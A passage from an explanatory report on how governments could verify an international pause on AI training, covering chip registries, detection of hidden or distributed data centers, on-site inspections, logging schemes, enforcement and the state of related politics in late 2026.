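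Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitors may need to cover data centers with as few as 5,000 chips. A site with 5,000 GB200s would need about 10 MW of IT power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, track new chips from production, and apply its training limit to a run's total FLOP. These limits don't depend on training happening at large sites, but they exempt very small clusters, a gap that Rahman examines.

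| Rule or method | Synchronous training | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold per building or site | Fails if every site is below it | Fails if every site is below it |
| Total per owner | Works if one owner has all the chips | Works if one owner has all the chips |
| Chip registry | Works for registered chips | Works for registered chips |
| Monitoring high-capacity links | Likely to reveal the connection | Likely to miss it |

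Totals for each owner would reveal the company with six sites, but not a run on chips that belong to several companies. A developer could also divide a run among cloud providers. Each provider would see only its own part, so Kryś and colleagues conclude that detection would be difficult unless providers shared information. The monitor would therefore need totals for each customer as well as each owner.

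A chip registry is more robust than monitoring by site, because spreading out a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and may increase it. For the same reason, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. The registry would have to include chips in small clusters, so it would cover many more owners and require much more checking. It would still miss chips sold before it began or smuggled since.

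Even with a complete registry, the monitor has to add up computing across sites. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center explains how its chips were used and shows that too little time is left over for a violation. Suppose twenty sites of 100 MW each leave 5 percent of their chips' time unexplained. That error may be tolerable at any one site, but the total equals the full output of a 100 MW site. Under the assumptions of the 1 GW example, that is 6.5×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than training Grok 4 took.

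Power readings have the same problem. In low-communication training, the chips within each site still work in step, so a fast meter might detect the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues looked for. But if a treaty allows small training runs, each site could appear to be doing a permitted one.

Monitoring high-capacity links works best against synchronous training, which needs a lot of bandwidth and specialised equipment at both ends. New fibre construction may be a clue, but companies can also use existing cables, and Microsoft repurposed some for its network. Low-communication training can fit within a data center's ordinary traffic, so a monitor would probably need to examine what the chips send each other to identify it. Baker and colleagues propose devices inside data centers that intercept this traffic for confidential analysis, but the technology still needs development and the monitor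 would need access to every site.

Other methods don't depend on the size of a site. Rahman recommends using whistleblowing and forensic accounting alongside chip tracking. He also recommends basing registration rules on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because in the simplest form of low-communication training, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model.

### Would the separate sites still be visible?

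Epoch AI expects large training runs to remain at large sites. Its 10 GW example is split across 23 sites, but each would still draw hundreds of megawatts and need cooling equipment that satellites can see. Every additional site brings more permits, more staff and another possible point of failure, so companies have good reasons to keep their sites big. Epoch expects them to build the largest sites they can power and to connect several only when they need more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes a similar view in its title.

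This argument is persuasive for commercial developers, but a state breaking a treaty has different incentives. Epoch itself says a network of a thousand or more very small data centers would have little advantage, except perhaps concealment. Kryś and colleagues warn that multi-site methods could make large training runs harder to detect.

The effect of spreading training across sites depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The table uses the assumptions of the 1 GW example for a 90-day run and ignores the extra compute that low-communication training may need.

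| Training compute | Total IT power | IT power per site, with ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 MW | 0.15 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15 MW | 1.5 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 150 MW | 15 MW |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1,500 MW | 150 MW |

Splitting a training run across sites weakens monitoring most at around 10^27 FLOP, where one conspicuous site could become ten that resemble ordinary data centers. At 10^28 FLOP, even a tenth of the run needs a site of the size that Epoch AI routinely studies. At 10^26 FLOP or below, the whole run could fit in one fairly small data center, so site monitoring would already be weak and splitting the run would make little difference. The exact range where splitting matters most depends on the detection floor, the size below which searches don't reliably find data centers.

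## Finding facilities that nobody has declared

Epoch AI usually starts its searches from public reports, but it has acknowledged that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news story, rumour or database, as 404 Media reported. A treaty monitor would be looking for exactly those sites. Without a tip, it would have to search whole regions for buildings that look or behave like data centers, and smaller sites are harder to spot.

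Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest detectable site would draw about 10 MW, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. They considered how well satellite images, aerial photographs, power records and human sources would detect sites ranging from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Could it go unnoticed? | Could it stay hidden if the operator tried? |
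|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Unlikely | Possible but difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unlikely | Possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Likely | Likely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The power figures are rough. Epoch AI's figures imply that 10,000 H100s need about 14 MW, but that the newer chips at Colossus 2 need only 8.5 MW for the same computing speed.

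Cooling explains most of the pattern. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1 MW site would probably use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

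This argument assumes that the operator of a 10 MW site chooses water cooling. Some much larger data centers don't use it, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans on the outside. Their size and substations help identify them, but a 10 MW site would be smaller and have less substation equipment.

### The evidence for 10 MW

The figure rests largely on an image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to detect whether a picture shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below that size. Those four were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

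Four sites are far too few to establish the smallest data center the classifier can detect. A classifier that found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true minimum could be anywhere in that gap. The classifier's perfect score on larger sites is encouraging, but its error rate could still be fairly high because the sample was small. If it had found 20 sites out of 20, for example, it could still be missing up to 14 percent of such sites.

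Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their estimate of the smallest detectable site also assumes that nobody is hiding it. If someone is, they think a monitor could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they say this part of their analysis is under-investigated.

### What fits under the floor

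Ten thousand H100s running at 35 percent utilisation for 90 days would do:

10,000 × 1.979×10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds = about 5×10^25 FLOP

That is roughly a ninth of Grok 4's training compute. Whether it matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit, and the proposed limits differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would set the limit at 10^25. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would set it at 10^27.

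| Training limit | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 hours | 190 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 17 days | 1,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.5 months | 19,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.6 years | 190,000 |

A single site below the estimated detection floor would pose little threat to a training limit of 10^27 FLOP unless it shared a run with many others. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a monitor would need to find sites drawing about 0.2 MW, a fiftieth of that floor.

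The amount of computing that fits under the floor also grows over time. If chips' computing per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, a 10 MW site built three years from now could do about four times as much computing as one built today.

### Buildings that look alike

Looking for smaller sites means checking many more buildings. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that the world had about 140 data centers above 100 MW and about 400 between 10 and 100 MW. Adding the low and high ends of their ranges for these two groups gives 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW.

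These numbers are probably too low. Pilz and Heim thought they had probably missed many small company data centers and many sites in China, and the industry has grown since. The 403 American sites that Guidi and colleagues studied had a median capacity of 36 MW, so about 200 sites in the United States alone are well above the floor.

Other buildings can also be mistaken for data centers. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, because they too are full of chips that run day and night. The EIA has identified 137 in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power. Data centers that draw around 1 MW can be confused with large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 0.1 MW, a data center's power use resembles that of millions of American businesses.

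Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other kinds. They suggest that thermal images might help find data centers in use, because chips that run constantly keep a building at nearly the same temperature all day. A cryptocurrency mine would probably show the same steady temperature. It is easier to rule out if its operator cooperates, because anyone can check a mine's output quickly and with near certainty, as Baker and colleagues note. A factory or hospital can't prove what it is in this way, though an inspector could recognise either from inside.

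### Why a good test still gives mostly false leads

Suppose a monitor has a list of 10,000 candidate buildings, one of which is a secret data center. A test flags a secret data center 95 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings. The monitor then applies a second test with the same error rates to every building the first one flagged.

| | Original list | After one test | After two tests |
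|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buildings left | 9,999 | About 100 | About 1 |
| Chance that the secret site is still on the list | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Chance that any one building left is the secret site | 0.01% | About 1% | About 47% |

After one test, about 99 percent of the leads are false, even though the test is right about almost every building. The second test leaves few enough leads for inspectors to visit, but there is a one in ten chance that the real site has been dropped.

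The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Aerial photographs would be a poor second test after satellite images, because both show the outside of the building and will often be wrong about the same buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten prefer to combine images with power records, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. That is a better pair, but someone who disguises a building will probably think about its power supply too.

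The error rates in this example are also optimistic for small sites. If each test caught only 30 percent of secret sites, only 9 percent would be caught by both. Finding nothing would then be very weak evidence that no secret sites exist.

### How missing chips limit a hidden cluster

A monitor who can't find a site can still estimate its maximum size, because a hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips have no known owner. This limit is loose, since a million H100s at 35 percent utilisation could match Grok 4's training compute in a little over eight days.

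The limit also works better against smugglers than against governments. A government could requisition chips from a company whose ownership of them is public knowledge, and those chips would not be among the million. Under a treaty, inspectors would therefore need to subtract the chips they had actually seen:

most chips that could be hidden = chips ever made − chips inspectors have found − chips known to be destroyed

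Even a 1 percent undercount of chip production could hide about 200,000 chips. If they were all H100s, they could do about 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

The chip count and the detection floor are more useful together. Those 200,000 H100s would need at least 200 MW, so an operator keeping every site under 10 MW would have to build and run about 20 sites. If the treaty also tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitors would then need to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began.

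### Data centers under the sea

Some researchers have suggested that a state might put a secret data center on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a model there. It estimates that the cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 sealed pods of about 2 MW each. No independently verified pod has been that powerful. The best-known one, which Microsoft ran off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kW and contained no GPUs.

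Power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry much more electricity than would be needed and seawater is an excellent coolant. Maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Common faults often require someone to clean or reconnect an optical link by hand.

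Fewer than 1 percent of the servers in Microsoft's underwater pod failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but nobody could repair those that did. The dry nitrogen inside the pod helps to protect chips but would not reduce faults in optical links. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could make up for the lack of repairs by installing a lot of spare equipment, if it accepted the cost and delay.

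Once running, such a site would be difficult to detect. In most open coastal waters, it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 cycles a second, but an underwater microphone would probably need to be within 5 to 20 km to pick this up, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make sounds in the same range.

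Construction would be easier to spot. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables the site would need, and satellites can track those ships and watch the shipyards able to build the pods. This check would miss a site finished before a treaty took effect, though repair ships might later draw attention to it.

Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is an unlikely choice because a site underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier to build and maintain. Their case is strong, but it offers little reassurance about hidden sites in general. They discuss sites on land only briefly, and nobody seems to have published an equally detailed study of how well searchers could find those.

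Agencies already use ground sensors to look for underground construction, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using them for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the sensors have to be close to the site. The sensors could therefore confirm a suspicion about a particular site but not search a whole country.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Large AI projects also need people, any of whom might reveal a secret site. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers.

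The number of people makes a large difference. If each of 287 people independently had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting a project, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.995^287 = 76%

With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports the project falls to about 10 percent. The 0.5 percent chance for each person is invented, and the real chances could be much lower, because a government would pick people it trusted and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear for this reason. They add that concealment can require more people, such as specialist contractors, while automating AI research could reduce the number a project needs.

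*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers in other industries. Over 90 percent were insiders, and about 80 percent of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives, who would know what a secret data center was for. But public lists include only people who spoke up, so they can't show how many others kept quiet.

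The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposes a government's secret project may risk prison as well as their career, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A government could also stop employees from contacting a monitor, so Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews.

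Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages, and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals without the other state's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help.

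Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical presence are data centers and chips, and it needs relatively few chips. He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new techniques in two leading models using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

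A tip or an intercepted message usually identifies a site that somebody then has to inspect. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever demanded such an inspection.

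## What verifying a pause would take

Governments that agreed to a pause would need to know what every large group of AI chips was doing for as long as the pause lasted, while a challenge inspection can establish only what one building contains. How hard verification would be depends on whether they agree to stop building large data centers, stop training new models above a threshold while existing models keep running, or switch the chips off.

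| Pause | What outsiders could confirm alone | What needs access on site |
|---|---|---|
| No new large data centers | Whether anyone is building or extending a large site | Whether operators are putting newer chips into old buildings |
| No training above a threshold | Roughly how much training a site could do | Whether it is doing any |
| Chips switched off | Whether a large site as a whole is running | Whether a small part of it still runs, and whether the chips are still there |

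### What each pause would ask of monitors

A pause on building is the easiest to check, because construction takes months and happens in the open. The agreement would have to specify what happens to unfinished sites. Epoch AI projects that letting Microsoft finish its Fairwater site in Wisconsin would add almost 1.9 GW of IT power by 2028.

This kind of pause would do little to stop training, since Colossus 2 could already do 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Capacity could also keep growing inside existing buildings. Google could almost triple the computing capacity of its first Omaha building by installing chips like those in the third, and satellite images might show only delivery trucks.

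A pause on training would let people keep using the AI they already have, which makes it more attractive politically but harder to check. Training and use run on the same chips, so data centres would go on drawing power and giving off heat during a pause. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods needing no consent are of limited use for this. They give such methods a supporting role in catching false or incomplete declarations. A fast power meter might detect the rhythm of training, but installing one in the right place requires the host's permission.

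If all the chips must be switched off, there is no permitted work to disguise a violation. Spinning fans or warm cooling equipment at a site that should be idle would be suspicious. But outside signals are too coarse to confirm that every chip is off. If 1 percent of the chips in the earlier 1 GW example kept running, they would draw about 10 MW and could do 6.5×10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A monitor would need seals and meters inside the building to rule that out.

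### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four agreements proposed in 2025: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Limit on computing speed |
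|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed Grok 4, with a licence, while a limit of 10^24 would rule out training another DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025 that took about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a 10^24 model more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

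They also set a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. Without it, a developer could keep improving a strong existing model. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam probably used more than 30 times as much compute as this limit allows.

Limits on speed deserve more attention than they usually get, because they restrict capacity, which outsiders can observe, rather than use. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s equals about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. If the limit applies to each site, a site at the limit would need about 11 months to reach 10^27 FLOP at 35 percent utilisation and would draw about 70 MW, enough for a satellite analyst to notice. *A Narrow Path* sets a limit ten times lower. A site that obeyed it would need nine years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit itself would largely prevent training runs of that size. But a site just above that limit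 would draw only about 7 MW, below the estimated detection floor.

Every limit in the table will block less each year if it stays fixed, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. The draft treaty therefore lets its members change the thresholds and restricts research that would make training more efficient.

Restricting research creates a new way to cheat. Scher describes a state that does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses the results in a larger, permitted run on monitored chips. He proposes having inspectors review the code and data of monitored runs for new methods. That might work, but it would show inspectors what developers most want to keep private.

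### Three tasks, two of them with a fallback

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, whatever the threshold, a scheme has to bring existing chips under monitoring, keep new chips from going unmonitored, and check that monitored chips are used only for permitted work.

The monitoring body would learn about most existing chips from their owners' declarations. Inspectors would count the declared chips, and the body would compare the count with production records. Scher and colleagues propose then moving the chips into a limited number of monitored facilities. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside those facilities amounts to two ordinary servers, worth about $500,000 in 2025, so many universities and small companies would have to give up direct control of their hardware. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips.

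Monitors would track new chips from the factory, and governments would refuse transfers of chips and chip-making machines to anyone outside the scheme unless there was a good reason to allow them.

The parties could stop a factory's production if monitors could not track its output, and cut a monitored site's power if monitors could not tell what it was doing. Both steps would be very expensive, but they mean that a monitoring failure need not become a violation. The parties have no such fallback for a site that nobody has found, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop. They also find that the eight proposals and studies they reviewed focus more on checking monitored chips than on tracking factory output or finding hidden chips.

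Their confidence about monitored chips depends on excluding gaming chips and ordinary processors from monitoring, but these could become useful for forbidden training as algorithms improve.

### Seals, inspectors and cameras

The simplest on-site method is a sealed shutdown. Inspectors would record the chips, disconnect the power, seal the racks, and install cameras and a meter. They would return without warning to check the seals. They wouldn't need to see any code, so the method exposes few secrets.

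Before sealing the racks, inspectors would have to switch on a random sample of machines to rule out replicas like those allegedly used in the Super Micro case.

Inspectors could also count chips and install cameras at a working data center. *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) plain-language version of its study by Scher and Thiergart, compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaties and says it could begin almost immediately. MIRI campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI, so it has a reason to present verification as feasible, but counting chips is not technically difficult.

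Inspectors and cameras could verify a shutdown, and could catch operators adding chips during a pause on building. Verifying a training pause would take something more, because a camera pointed at a rack can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

### Keeping logs and re-running a sample

One way to check what chips did is to have the operator keep a log and then test whether the log is true. A scheme that combined the methods described by Scher and Thiergart and by Harack and colleagues would work roughly like this:

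1. The operator records the code, data, chips and running time of every job, and saves copies of any model in training along the way.
2. It gives the monitor a cryptographic commitment to each record. This is a short string calculated from the data. It does not reveal the data, but it will no longer match if the operator changes the record later.
3. The monitor picks pieces of the logged work at random.
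4. A computer that both sides trust re-runs each piece and compares the results with the log.
5. The monitor adds up the chip time that the log explains and checks that too little remains for a violation.

The effort this takes depends heavily on the threshold. For the table, suppose the operator of the 1 GW site did one forbidden run, just large enough to reach the limit, and logged it as other work. Suppose also that re-running any piece of that run always shows that the log is false.

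| Limit | Time the whole site needs to reach it | Share of the site's work in 90 days | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 20 minutes | 0.015% | About 19,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 hours | 0.15% | About 1,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 14 days | 15% | 18 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − share)^checks = 0.05. Each piece can be small, so even 19,500 checks might be practical with automation. The third column shows a more serious problem. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the monitor would have to account for all but 0.015 percent of the site's possible work, and ordinary faults and restarts take up far more than that.

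Honest operators would also have trouble accounting for their chip time. The operation count for Beam implies that Reflection's chips achieved about 13 percent of their maximum speed. A monitor who believed that 35 percent was possible could conclude that the same work needed less than 40 percent of the chip time, and ask what the operator did with the rest. Baker and colleagues list estimating how fast a given job could have run on a given cluster among the unsolved research problems. Checking work by re-running it is also difficult, because the same code can round numbers slightly differently on different chips, and the monitor needs a way to tell rounding from fraud.

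### Limiting the links between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on hardware that can still serve users. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that users send and receive, but it is impractical for the huge updates that chips in different groups would have to exchange to train a model together. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and that inspectors would not need to see any code.

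A rough calculation shows why it could work. If each of the 128 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second and each token took 32 bits, the group would send out about 4 megabits a second. That would fit within a limit of 10 megabits a second on the link, but one full exchange for a model with a trillion parameters is 16 terabits, which would take 18.5 days at that speed.

Compression weakens this protection. Covenant-72B's contributors compressed their updates 146-fold, and at that rate the exchange would take about three hours. If each training step takes 10 seconds, three hours is about 1,100 steps, roughly twice the 500-step gap at which DiLoCo lost only a little performance. Training would probably suffer more but might still be possible.

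A group of 128 chips can also do a fair amount of training by itself. At 35 percent utilisation, 128 GB200s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 52 days and 10^25 in about 17 months. Link limits therefore work better for enforcing the higher thresholds. Enforcing the draft treaty's limit would require much smaller groups, which might be too small to run the largest existing models.

Chips that can run models but not train them would make monitoring much simpler. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI cautions that a determined state might be able to train on them anyway. A treaty would need chips designed to prevent training.

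### Protecting secrets and sovereignty

Re-running a job means giving someone the code, the data and the model, which may be a leading developer's most valuable property. If a military or an intelligence agency uses the same data center, the log could also reveal state secrets.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties would build and guard together. The operator would send encrypted records there, agreed software would check them, and only the result would leave. They describe two ways to ensure the records are genuine. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets agreed code run on data the other party can't read. The other puts new devices on the network to make cryptographic commitments to all passing traffic.

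Confidential computing already exists, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough to resist a well-funded state, and Harack and colleagues themselves list its resistance to very sophisticated attacks as a subject for research. The network devices don't rely on the chip's security, but their cost and difficulty at full scale are unknown.

A government may also object to having inspectors at all, however little they learn. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their analysis and accept that sovereignty concerns may stop a treaty before any technical limit does.

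Scher and Thiergart observe that more access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. For anyone who wants a pause soon, the central choice seems to be how much access to allow. Governments could verify a good deal within months if they let foreign inspectors into their data centers for long periods and, for a training pause, let them see some code. If they keep the inspectors out or the code private, they will probably have to wait for better devices.

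### How long the preparation would take

The three most detailed studies agree that states could eventually verify rules on AI training, but differ on what is possible today.

| Study | Could start soon | Would take longer | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections and cameras | A secure add-on processor in under two years, and years of research for most other methods | Probably feasible even if needed very soon, given strong political will |
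| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Security features in chips, network taps and power sensors | Feasible once research makes the technical methods hard to evade |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to share knowledge or pool resources | External devices in perhaps several months, new chip features in several years | Rules on data center computing not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |

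Much of the disagreement about what could be verified today comes from different assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders are committed to cooperation and will accept intrusive inspections. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case in which training works well across many small sites, algorithms improve fast, and the rules must cover secret military uses without exposing them. A real treaty might face easier conditions than that, but would probably have less goodwill than Scher and Thiergart assume.

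The studies differ on how far to rely on people. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three based on technology and three on people, and say that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. They admit that it is unclear how well the human layers would work. Harack and colleagues consider human methods too unreliable for an agreement to depend on and would use them alongside technical checks. Their caution seems justified, because a state can pick loyal staff.

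All these timetables are expert judgements about systems that, for the most part, nobody has built or tried to defeat. The shortest one, several months for external devices, looks optimistic given the open questions that Harack and colleagues themselves list. The studies are also not fully independent, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who each helped write one of the other two, also co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report.

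The longer a verification system takes to build, the lower the compute limit it has to enforce, which the timetables leave out. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about 240-fold in five years. A system that took five years to build would have to enforce a limit of about 4×10^24 FLOP to block an ability that would take 10^27 FLOP today.

### What happens after a breach

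Inspectors might detect a violation only after someone has copied the trained model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, so someone could copy it long before inspectors finished re-running the logs. Closing the data center afterwards would prevent the next training run but leave the copies in place.

Monitors therefore need warning signs before a forbidden run is complete. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear agreements do. A blocked camera or a broken seal would then justify a response before anyone had proved that the site was training a model. Several of the proposals would also require approval from an authority before a large run, so an unapproved run would be a breach as soon as it began.

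How quickly monitors must act depends on how close the rivals are. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a violation hidden for six months could erase the American lead.

Their draft treaty would punish violations with sanctions and visa bans, and would let members disrupt dangerous AI projects if necessary. Such threats are riskier when the evidence is ambiguous, as a gap in a log usually would be. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, particularly where the monitoring equipment could also switch off the chips. That protects against abuse, but if the United States and China both had to agree, either could block a response to its own violation. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should follow a breach, and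 enforcement may be the least developed part of the subject.

### Where politics stand in December 2026

No government has agreed to any of these pauses. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and offer a staged version that starts from current policy. Two recent initiatives use some of the language of verification, but neither would verify compute.

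On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described internal risk reviews, outside auditors and evaluators, and company boards that review the auditors' reports. The companies are due to hire the auditors by December 31, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

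These auditors would examine how companies control their models. The commitments Zuckerberg described do not limit how much a company can train or require anyone to count its chips, and the reports go to the company's own board. A rival government would learn little from them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also supported the rapid expansion of data centers that day, which is the opposite of a pause on building.

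Britain wants an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. None of them mentions training compute, chips or data centers.

The independent checks come closest to verification. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that experts would check whether developers were managing risks effectively and might be embedded in developers' laboratories. Experts with that access could in principle also see how much a company trains, but Burnham did not propose this. Secrecy is already a problem for outside scrutiny. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the exchange published by the MP who questioned him,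 includes a complaint that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

The British government has put international talks ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and its AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, says that Britain will have to contend with American reservations and Chinese ambitions, and that its first aim will be consensus on technical standards. Even a successful compact could therefore leave the amount of training unlimited.

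US senators want to attach chip-location rules to the annual defence bill. These rules would help verify a pause more than either initiative would, although they are meant to stop smuggling and would not cover chips that stay in the United States.
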